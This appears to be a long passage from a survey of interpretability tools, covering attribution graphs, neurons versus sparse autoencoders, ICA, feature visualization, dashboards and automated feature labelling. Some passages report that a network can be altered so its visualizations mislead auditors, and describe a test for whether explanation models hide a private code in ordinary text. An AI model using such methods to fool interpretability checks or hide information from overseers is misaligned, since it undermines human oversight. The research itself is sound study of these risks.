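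Learned features can still be polysemantic. One feature in a graph about Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, but Ameisen and colleagues kept it because it was relevant to that prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a wider disappointment with such features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to logically unrelated text. This is a blogger's summary, not a measurement, but it fits the Jordan example.

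### What error nodes hide

In the notation above, an error node represents the difference y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ) at one token position. Adding these differences back makes the activations on the prompt match the original model's exactly, but a reader who traces a path back to an error node cannot trace it any further.

How much this matters depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled letters and random capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords, and the model refused. The researchers could see that features related to refusal were active at the end, but they could not trace what had activated them because almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. People who want to know why a model refused, or failed to refuse, will often be looking at strange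 prompts.

The researchers' replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that reaches it from the prompt's tokens through features, rather than starting at an error node. In one example graph, built with the cross-layer design, the score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence came from error nodes, which are unexplained. With separate transcoders for each layer, the score was only 0.37. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features, and here the two graphs were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. The cross-layer design therefore helps most when a reader wants to trace a path back to the prompt.

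### The case for neurons

A display of neurons needs no error nodes or second network. Ameisen and colleagues used neurons as a baseline for evaluating transcoders. Because a neuron's strong activations tend to be easier to interpret than its weak ones, they set every activation below a threshold to zero and tried many thresholds. Both kinds of transcoder achieved substantially better trade-offs between interpretability, sparsity and accuracy than neurons did.

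Arora and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about neurons by studying Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave it the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "are" than "is". They then searched for a small set of neurons, or circuit, that could maintain this difference while all the others were held at their average activations. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to do this almost perfectly. When the researchers held those neurons at their averages instead and left the rest alone, the difference almost vanished. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

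Researchers have argued that earlier comparisons of neurons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) measured the wrong numbers, because they used the MLP's outputs as the neuron baseline. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives each neuron a special status. A further matrix then mixes the neurons to produce the output, so there is no particular reason for a single number in the output to mean anything. Switching from the outputs to the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

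These results conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues less than they may seem to. Arora and colleagues counted how many units a task needs, mainly on four sentence templates, whereas the interpretability scores measure how easily someone can explain a unit from the texts that activate it. A neuron can be essential to verb agreement and also respond to something unrelated in other texts. This would not harm the circuit, but it would confuse anyone who opened the neuron's dashboard. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes such polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models and proposes a system of several AI agents to explain them.

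### A second look at the cat and car neuron

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, challenged the evidence for polysemanticity in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that he and others had misread the cat and car neuron, which a 2020 paper he co-wrote had helped make famous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks the neuron detects a pointed V shape, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes suppress it.

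If Cammarata is right, the problem was how researchers described the images. They saw two familiar objects and wrote down two nouns, which may have made one shape look like two unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues had warned in 2018 that turning pictures into words loses detail. Cammarata, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), suggests asking how one would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

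The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole appears to be one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from neurons extending their role step by step. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then included "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

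Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. With current AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% is not comparable to the 90% for Qwen, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

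IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. The loose definition is the bigger problem for an interface. Almost any list of texts has something in common if the description is broad enough, but a dashboard reader needs a description that predicts when the neuron will respond. The essay is a working hypothesis, and Cammarata has promised a technical paper with the details of the language-model experiments.

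Neuron displays have returned. Neuronpedia began as a game in which players explained neurons, then turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In November 2026 it announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Learned features still outnumber neurons on the site, with more than 64 million for the Gemma 3 models alone.

Another option is to change the model so that its neurons are easier to understand. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that an activation function they called the softmax linear unit increased the share of neurons that seemed to match human concepts. More recently, OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced labels for all the MLP neurons and residual channels of one such model, which writes Python code, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse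 Transformers*. This approach can help with models built for study, but not with models already trained in the usual way.

### Directions without a large dictionary

Neuronpedia's November announcement also included a method that lies between neurons and SAEs. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) looks for meaningful directions with independent component analysis (ICA), a decades-old statistical technique, to reduce the data and computation required. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, required hundreds of autoencoders, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Liu and Han fit ICA to each layer using one million activations.

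ICA relies on the shape of the readings along a direction. A random direction mixes many influences, so its readings across a million tokens form something close to a bell curve. A direction that stands for a concept should look different, with readings near zero on most tokens and a few very large ones. The method has three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation, so that the readings are centred on zero.
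2. Rescale the space so that readings have the same spread in every direction and are uncorrelated. Only the shape of the curve can now distinguish one direction from another.
3. Rotate a set of perpendicular directions until their readings differ as much as possible from a bell curve.

Standard software often failed at the third step on language models. On GPT-2 Small, it produced usable results for only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to 10, mainly by first scaling every activation vector to the same length and by accepting a layer once most of its directions had settled.

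The researchers then compared the directions with public SAEs on two tests. The first measured whether a simple classifier could recognize a category of text from just a few units, and ICA was competitive. In the second, they removed the units most relevant to one category and checked whether recognition of that category got worse while recognition of the others was unaffected. ICA did better than the SAEs when they removed a small or moderate number of units. Removing 500 did more harm to recognition of the other categories, because 500 is a large share of the units ICA finds.

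ICA and SAEs don't find the same units. For three of the ICA directions with close SAE counterparts, the cosine similarity was between 0.68 and 0.75 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), and many other ICA directions had no close counterpart. In the *ICA Lens* website's example sentence about banking, most of the selected SAE features peak at a single word or short phrase, while the ICA readings rise and fall more gradually across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". ICA directions may therefore be better for showing a passage's topic, and SAE features for showing which word mattered.

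ICA can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions. In the earlier example with citations, HTTP requests and Korean, it could find at most two directions for three concepts. If superposition is as common as theorized, ICA will miss or mix many concepts that a large dictionary could separate. It also describes the residual stream one layer at a time, so it doesn't provide the linear edges that make transcoders useful in graphs. Liu and Han recommend it as a first look at a model, to help researchers decide which layers are worth training an SAE on.

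## Showing what a feature responds to: synthesized images and text excerpts

Any unit's activation is only a number until the reader knows what the unit responds to. Interfaces show the inputs that activate the unit most, as synthesized images in the 2018 interfaces and as text excerpts in language-model tools. The reader has to infer from these what the unit responds to, and may be wrong.

### Synthesizing an image for a channel

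Feature visualization uses gradients to adjust the input instead of the weights, which stay fixed. For a channel, the aim is to find:

x* = the image x for which a(x) is largest

Here a(x) is the channel's average activation over all positions in the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, search for this image by gradient ascent:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
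2. Run the network on it and calculate how a(x) would change if each pixel's colour values changed slightly.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises a(x): new x = x + η × gradient, where η sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat. The article's images took 2,560 steps, using a refined version of this rule.

Changing the objective shows a different part of the network. The objective can be the activity of one neuron at one position, the score for a category, or the activity of a whole layer. DeepDream made its pictures using a whole-layer objective.

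Used on its own, this procedure produces noise. The image fills with fine, repetitive patterns that excite the channel strongly but don't occur in photographs. The researchers did not fully understand why, though part of the cause seems to be the steps at which the network shrinks its grid of positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. To get a legible picture, designers have to restrict the search, a practice known as regularization. *Feature Visualization* sorts the restrictions into three families:

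- Penalizing fine detail, for example by blurring the image at every step. This removes noise, but it also discourages real edges.
- Moving the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive the movement can grow. The article's settings shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and rescale it by up to 5%.
- Using a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the classifier and which from the second model.

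The article's images also depend on representing each picture as a sum of waves of different widths, instead of a grid of pixels, and scaling the waves so that fine patterns no longer grow fastest. The researchers could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also changes which images it finds.

A single image may show only part of what a channel detects. One channel in layer mixed4a produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. To find out what else excited it, the researchers synthesized several images at once and rewarded them for being different. For each image, they calculated a table G of how strongly each pair of channels in the layer responds at the same positions:

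G(i, j) = sum over positions of (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j)

The table captures textures and colours but ignores where they are in the image. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between these tables, summed over all pairs of images:

diversity = −(sum over pairs of images of the cosine similarity of their tables)

The search then maximizes both activation and diversity. For the supposed dog-head channel, some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. Fur texture was the only thing they had in common. Photographs from the dataset, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture, broadly confirmed this. The diversity term can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, because it pushes the images to differ. It can also reveal that a channel responds to a mixture of things. The images for one channel in mixed4e showed cats,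 foxes and cars, much the same combination that Cammarata now interprets as a V shape.

### Causes and correlates

*Feature Visualization* uses synthesized images, although it would be much easier to search a dataset for the photographs that activate a channel most. It prefers them because they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show whether a channel responds to the eye or to the whole face. A synthesized image starts as noise and changes only in ways that raise the channel's activation. If it ends up full of eyes without faces, the channel presumably responds to eyes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses synthesized images for the same reason, but says that other methods would also work.

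The 2017 article acknowledges that dataset photographs have one large advantage over optimized images, which is that they include examples that activate a channel weakly or moderately as well as strongly. Optimization usually produces only extreme examples.

The causal argument has two gaps. First, a synthesized image contains patterns that raise the activation and that the regularizers allow, so the designers' choices influence what the viewer sees. Second, even if a pattern causes the response to the synthesized image, something else may cause the response to an ordinary photograph. These gaps make it worth testing what people learn from the images, though neither shows that the images mislead anyone.

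### What people learn from the images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people understood the channels of GoogLeNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN). Participants saw reference images that excited a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The reference images were synthesized with the 2017 method in some trials and were photographs from the dataset in others.

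Participants did better with photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, than with synthesized images, which they had expected to work better. In the first experiment, the ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthesized images, where guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 91% with photographs and 72% with synthesized images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image per channel, as was usual in the 2018 interfaces, the scores fell to 73% and about 64%, respectively. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not score significantly higher on channels the researchers had picked for their clear images than on random ones.

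One objection is that the new pictures were also photographs, which favoured photographic references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network treats natural inputs. This reply works well for a semantic dictionary, which accompanies a photograph. However, the test measured whether people could recognize a photograph that strongly excited a feature, which they could do by relying on correlations. For example, a person who wrongly believes that an eye detector detects faces will still choose the photograph with a face.

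Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore tested the causal claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. If synthesized images isolate causes, people who have seen them should be better at predicting how the activation changes when a square hides the dog's head.

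| Reference images | Choosing the more exciting photograph (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | Choosing the less harmful square (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized | 82% | about 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

The study recruited 323 people online, and its two first authors, who took the test as experts, scored only slightly higher than the recruits. Synthesized images helped, but not significantly more than photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Even without reference images, people were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the two copies contained some clues. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible scored about 63%.

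The squares had a fixed size, so they often covered too much or too little of the image, and the task was harder when the two copies had similar activations. A more precise test might reveal a causal advantage that this one missed. So far, synthesized images have not been shown to have that advantage, which was the main reason for choosing them.

### What a maximum leaves out

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied the network rather than its users. They first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesized images show almost anything, including the Mona Lisa, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. In one altered version of GoogLeNet, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This matters when an outside auditor has to rely on the images and the developer has something to hide, but less when researchers are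 studying their own models.

Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for ordinary networks, based on the idea that a synthesized image for the category "cat" should activate roughly the same hidden units as photographs of cats. They measured how similar the activations were at each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs from different categories, such as a cat and a pizza. The synthesized images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of GoogLeNet, and the score rose only in the last third.

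The check used images for the output categories, because researchers know for certain what those units should respond to. The channels in the 2018 interfaces are in hidden layers, so the result casts doubt on their images but doesn't test them directly. It also confirms the second gap in the causal argument, that a synthesized image can activate the right unit through a different path in the network than a photograph does.

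The paper also gives a mathematical reason for caution. Suppose that two channels respond most to the same picture of a floppy ear and least to the same blank image. The first also responds at half strength to all other fur, which the second ignores. Someone who has seen only the two extreme images can't distinguish the channels, or predict how either will respond to a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary neural network unit, knowing the inputs that produce the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, doesn't guarantee any useful prediction about other inputs. It doesn't even guarantee that someone can tell whether a new activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value. Reliable predictions require strong additional knowledge, for example that the activation varies linearly with a single number.

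This result is about guarantees and doesn't show that synthesized images are usually uninformative. People who scored 82% with them had clearly learned something. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always combining them with dataset examples. The same reasoning applies to a list of a unit's strongest text excerpts, because it too shows only the top of the unit's activation range.

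### Why the method does not carry over to text

Gradient ascent needs an input that can change gradually, as a pixel's color can. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted this way. A language model does convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which software can adjust gradually. But the result almost never matches the embedding of an actual token, so there is no text to show the reader.

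*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) measured how far from real words such a search ends up. BERT is an older Google language model with a vocabulary of about 30,500 tokens. For each of 924 neurons, the researchers optimized a one-token input that didn't have to match a real token, then compared it with the vocabulary token that activated the neuron most. The optimized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best vocabulary tokens.

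The optimized inputs did not resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, whereas "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that excited the neuron most, so displaying the nearest words would have been misleading. When the researchers optimized an input for a group of neurons that all respond to a given word, they needed about 250 to 450 neurons to get a result close to real words.

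Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't generally stand for words, and that explanations based on words miss most of what a neuron can do. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is less convincing because they used no regularization. In image work, a search without regularization produces noise that activates a neuron far more than any photograph does, and designers don't treat this noise as evidence of what the neuron detects. An embedding that no text could produce is probably the equivalent of that noise.

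### Searching for readable strings

Another approach is to search only among real tokens. According to Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, earlier attempts to optimize embeddings and then switch to the nearest tokens could lose most of the activation. Their own method borrows a search technique from research on adversarial attacks, which look for prompts that make a model misbehave. They call the method "dreaming", because "feature visualization" seemed the wrong name for something with no pictures. It scores a prompt t as follows:

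score(t) = f(t) − λ × (average surprise per token)

Here f(t) is the activation of the unit, and the surprise of a token is −log of the probability that the language model gave it after the preceding tokens. Gibberish is surprising, so λ does the job of a regularizer. Because the best value of λ varies from unit to unit, the method works with eight values at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
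2. Use gradients to estimate how replacing each token would change the score, and shortlist the 512 most promising replacements at each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlist, and run the model on all of them.
4. Keep the best prompt for each value of λ, and repeat the cycle 300 times.

The method uses the gradient only to choose which replacements to try, then keeps or rejects them based on the model's actual response. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt and builds a new set from it, since the search easily gets stuck.

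The researchers tried it on Pythia-12B, an open language model with about 12 billion parameters. These are three of the prompts it found for a neuron in layer 17:

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and | 2.10 | 49 |
| Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 3.03 | 94 |
| UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA | 3.54 | 3,595 |

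Perplexity measures how predictable a text is. A value of 94 means that each token was about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 94 equally likely tokens. The first two prompts are readable and suggest that the neuron is related to television. The third activates the neuron more strongly but is close to nonsense, so it is harder to interpret.

Optimization worked best on a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases that introduce examples. Many of its triggers, such as "i.e." and "for example", would also turn up in a search of ordinary text. But optimization also found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example", which excite the neuron more than a single phrase does. This suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. Ordinary text would rarely contain such combinations, so this additive effect would probably not have been visible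 in excerpts.

Other results were weaker. A neuron in layer 3 responded to words like "subsystem", to numbered list items and to "depending", and the prompts did not make its role clear. Results also depended on the random starting point. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The researchers also optimized prompts for random directions in the residual stream and compared them with the best matches in 100 million tokens of real text. The optimized prompts produced higher activations when they could be arbitrarily unpredictable, but slightly lower ones when they had to be about as predictable as real text.

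Dreaming is also slow, taking about 200 seconds per run on one graphics card. Running it once for each of the roughly 12 million active features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would take one card about 76 years, even if their model were no slower than Pythia. A scan through a dataset takes the same time however many features it covers, so it suits large collections much better. Thompson and colleagues did not try dreaming on features from sparse autoencoders, but thought this would be very valuable. Dreaming may be most useful for examining a few features already found in a browser.

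### The parts of a feature dashboard

Language-model tools mostly use dataset examples, which the 2017 article rejected as a main method. A feature dashboard typically shows the text excerpts that activate the feature most, excerpts that activate it less, a histogram of its activations, and the output tokens that it promotes and suppresses. The dashboards that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 have these parts, and many later ones add a short written label. Some papers call this display a feature visualization too, although it contains nothing synthesized.

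The excerpts that activate a feature most strongly are a natural place to start, and shading helps narrow down what the feature responds to by showing the tokens where it was active. If twenty excerpts are about cooking but only the word "until" is shaded in each, the feature is probably about something other than cooking. The shaded token is not always the cause of the activation, since attention can let a name make a feature active on a comma ten words later.

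Thompson and colleagues address this in a separate display, which tries 32 replacements for each token in a prompt and colours the token by how far the activation can fall. In their examples, a neuron in layer 2 depended mainly on tokens near the end of the prompt, while the television neuron in layer 17 depended on earlier ones. Replacing tokens is the textual equivalent of covering part of a photograph with a square. It recovers some of the causal evidence that designers gave up when they chose excerpts over optimization, but it requires many extra runs of the model.

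Excerpts from across the activation range help readers avoid mistaking a feature's strongest responses for its typical ones. Above an activation of 5, Pythia's "example" neuron responds almost only to phrases about examples, but below 5, many other kinds of text activate it. The top excerpts alone would make it look like a clean detector, while a few from the middle of the range would reveal the mixture. No single synthesized image can show this mixture, which is the best argument for using a dataset.

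The histogram shows how common each level of activation is, which these excerpts don't. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, and 9,000 of those activations are in the lowest tenth of its range. Twenty top excerpts would cover 0.2% of its activations, and a reader should give more weight to the excerpts with weak activations. By contrast, the Neuronpedia feature for the word "dashboard" was active on only about 90 tokens in its sample, so a page could show nearly all of them.

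Lists of promoted and suppressed tokens don't depend on any choice of text, and they help most with features whose role is to produce a word. A feature that makes the model output "during" may be active on many unrelated words, because what its excerpts share is the next word. The excerpts alone would look confusing, but a list of promoted tokens headed by "during" would explain them. If the excerpts and the list point to the same concept, two fairly independent sources support the interpretation. However, the list includes only the feature's direct effect on the output. Features in early layers work mostly through later ones, so their lists are often meaningless.

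### How one corpus can mislead

Everything on the dashboard except the list of output tokens depends on the corpus, the body of text that the designers searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how much the choice of corpus can matter. They gave BERT sentences from four corpora and, for each neuron in a random sample from the last layer, looked at the ten sentences that activated it most. The sample included neuron 221.

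Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as the Battle of Britain. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Any one of these lists would have convinced most readers that they knew what the neuron detects, but the three lists suggest interpretations that have almost nothing in common.

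Other neurons were similar to neuron 221. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random sentences, and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. However, they also saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which nobody would expect to represent a concept. A coherent list of top excerpts is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning, or that it is a better choice than a random direction.

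Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language, and BERT represents the four corpora so differently that a simple classifier can tell them apart. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. Third, people tend to see patterns, and one annotator found about three times as many per set as another.

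The researchers did find some directions that kept their meaning across corpora. They looked for tokens that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. About 23–30% of neuron–token pairs showed this trend in any one corpus, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. They advise checking every interpretation on several datasets.

It is unclear how strongly this applies to current dashboards. The study used one activation per sentence from BERT's last layer, whereas a dashboard records a feature's activation at every token, which gives much more specific evidence of what the feature responds to. Sparse autoencoders are also trained to find directions that, unlike random ones, are active on few inputs. Both differences should make the illusion less common.

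But excerpts from one corpus can still leave out part of what a feature does. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on photographs of the bridge, which no collection of text excerpts could have shown. A dashboard built from web pages may also miss how a feature behaves on computer code or in conversations with a chatbot. Designers could repeat the 2021 test with little effort by showing a feature's top excerpts from several corpora side by side, so readers could check whether the pattern holds.

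## Describing a feature in words

Adding excerpts from more corpora gives readers better evidence but more to read. Feature browsers save them time by putting a short written label on each dashboard, such as "cities" or "sounds". Olah and colleagues warned in 2018 against reducing what a unit detects to words, but designers of language-model tools later did so.

### The 2018 case against words

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues preferred canonical examples, meaning typical samples of what a unit responds to, over descriptions in words. They argued that words lose detail, as when one name covers several different floppy-ear detectors, and that some familiar sights have no name. A network may also learn abstractions that are alien to people, which they thought words could not describe at all.

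In a language model, the samples are also made of words, so the objection becomes a preference for samples over summaries. Labels still lose detail. For example, the label "Digital" would hide the differences between the three features for that word in the acronym graph. The shortage of names matters less, because a language model learns from text that people wrote, and much of what helps to predict such text already has a name, such as a city, a citation or the past tense. Labels can also be whole phrases. But a model may still form alien abstractions by dividing up human text in ways people don't.

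Descriptions also have advantages over samples. They can state an exception, as in "American cities except New York and Los Angeles", which a page of excerpts can't show. They also predict which new texts will activate the feature, so researchers can score them by checking whether those predictions are right.

### Why the tools needed labels

A layer of GoogLeNet has hundreds of channels, few enough for a viewer to scan as small pictures. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has roughly 12 million active features. Reading all their dashboards at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. Users need text search to find a feature, so each feature needs a description in words.

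Attribution graphs need labels because each node has room for only a few words, and a reader tracing a path can't study twenty excerpts at every step. The 2018 interfaces used synthesized pictures for this purpose because viewers can take them in at a glance. Labels are the closest textual equivalent, even though they are the kind of summary Olah and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Writing and scoring a label

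People can't write millions of labels by hand, so language models write most of them. Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues introduced the best-known method in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has four steps:

1. Collect the excerpts that activate the unit most, and record its activation on each token.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short explanation of what activates the unit.
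3. Give a model the explanation and some other excerpts, without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token. This step is called simulation.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations:

score = correlation between simulated and real activations

A score of 1 means the predicted and actual activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on the names of Korean cities and 0 on everything else, and the test words are Paris, Seoul, river, Busan, Chicago and bread. With the label "cities", the simulator predicts 8 for all four cities, and the score is 0.5. With "Korean cities", the score is 1. Without Paris and Chicago in the test, "cities" would also score 1, so the score depends on whether the test includes near misses.

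Simulation is slow because it requires a prediction for every token. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that require less computation, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, a model reads the label and several excerpts and judges which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are highlighted, and the model judges whether the feature was active on those tokens.

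The two tests catch different mistakes. For example, if the feature that is active on the word "until" in recipes were wrongly labeled "cooking", the label could do well in detection, because it separates recipes from most other text. It should do worse in fuzzing, because it fits a highlight on "onions" at least as well as one on "until".

### Labels that use promoted tokens

For a long time, Neuronpedia's main labelling method followed Bills and colleagues. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a replacement designed partly for attribution graphs. The old method showed the labelling model which tokens activated a feature, but not which output tokens the feature promoted. The new one shows it the promoted tokens and a list of the tokens that immediately followed the strongest activations.

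The second list helps with features whose role is to produce the next word. For one feature in a transcoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, the old method gave the label "citation numbers", even when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote it. Every token after the feature's top activations was "8", so the new method gave the label "say 8". The promoted tokens didn't help because they were unrelated to the number.

Another feature's old label was a mixture of locations, political words and code. The tokens the feature promoted were all cities, and its new label is "cities". Lin presents this as an improvement, and the new label is easier to read in a graph. But the two labels may describe different things, because the feature could respond to a mixture of texts and still promote city names. The new label would then leave out what activates the feature.

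The method is also designed to give short explanations, and it shortened one from 23 words to "sounds". Lin acknowledges that it may miss subtle patterns across longer passages because it often uses lists of tokens instead of full contexts, though he had not found an example. As evidence, he presents a few chosen features and reports no scores. Neuronpedia ran the method only on layers 16 to 25 of the model, which makes sense because features in late layers have the most direct effect on the output.

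### Several labels for one neuron

A single label can't properly describe a unit that responds to unrelated things. If the labelling model has to cover them all, it tends to write something vague that predicts the activations poorly. NeuronScope, the system of AI agents from Liu and colleagues, writes several labels for each neuron:

1. One agent reads the texts that activate the neuron most and lists every plausible trigger, without trying to choose between them.
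2. Another splits the list into single conditions, each specific enough to be proved false.
3. A third groups conditions with similar meanings, so each group stands for one concept.
4. The last agent rewrites the explanation for each group, using the scores of earlier versions as feedback. Most of the improvement comes within five rounds.

The system found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron on four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each explanation's score measures how well it predicts activations. Rewriting the explanations raised the average scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, to between 0.39 and 0.66, so even the rewritten explanations leave a lot unexplained.

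The main comparison is with the same system without the rewriting step, so it shows that feedback helps but doesn't show whether splitting a neuron's meaning helps. The number of concepts also depends on how finely the agents divide and group the conditions, which may partly explain why it is higher than Cammarata's estimate for a larger Qwen model would suggest.

Researchers still label some features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started with automated labels for their graphs, but generally found human labels more reliable. Labelling by hand is practical for the few dozen nodes in a published diagram, but not for a whole dictionary. It is reasonable to use automated labels for searching and to read a feature's dashboard before relying on its label.

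### Natural Language Autoencoders

Someone has to interpret what sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs display, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that step in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like a sparse autoencoder, their Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into something readable and then rebuilds the activation from it, but the readable form is a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of features.

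The system consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt in which an activation h, the residual stream at one token in one layer, takes the place of a token's embedding. It then writes an explanation z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training makes this error as small as possible:

error = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

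The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to h. The trained NLAs reached a fraction of variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 means its output is always exactly right.

The error term doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In some early runs, the text was garbled even though the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be thinking about while reading a passage. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. These steps keep the text readable, but the explanations take on the style of Claude's summaries and perhaps some of Claude's assumptions.

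The two models could still have developed a private code hidden in ordinary sentences. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the explanations' bullet points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is probably in the meaning of the text.

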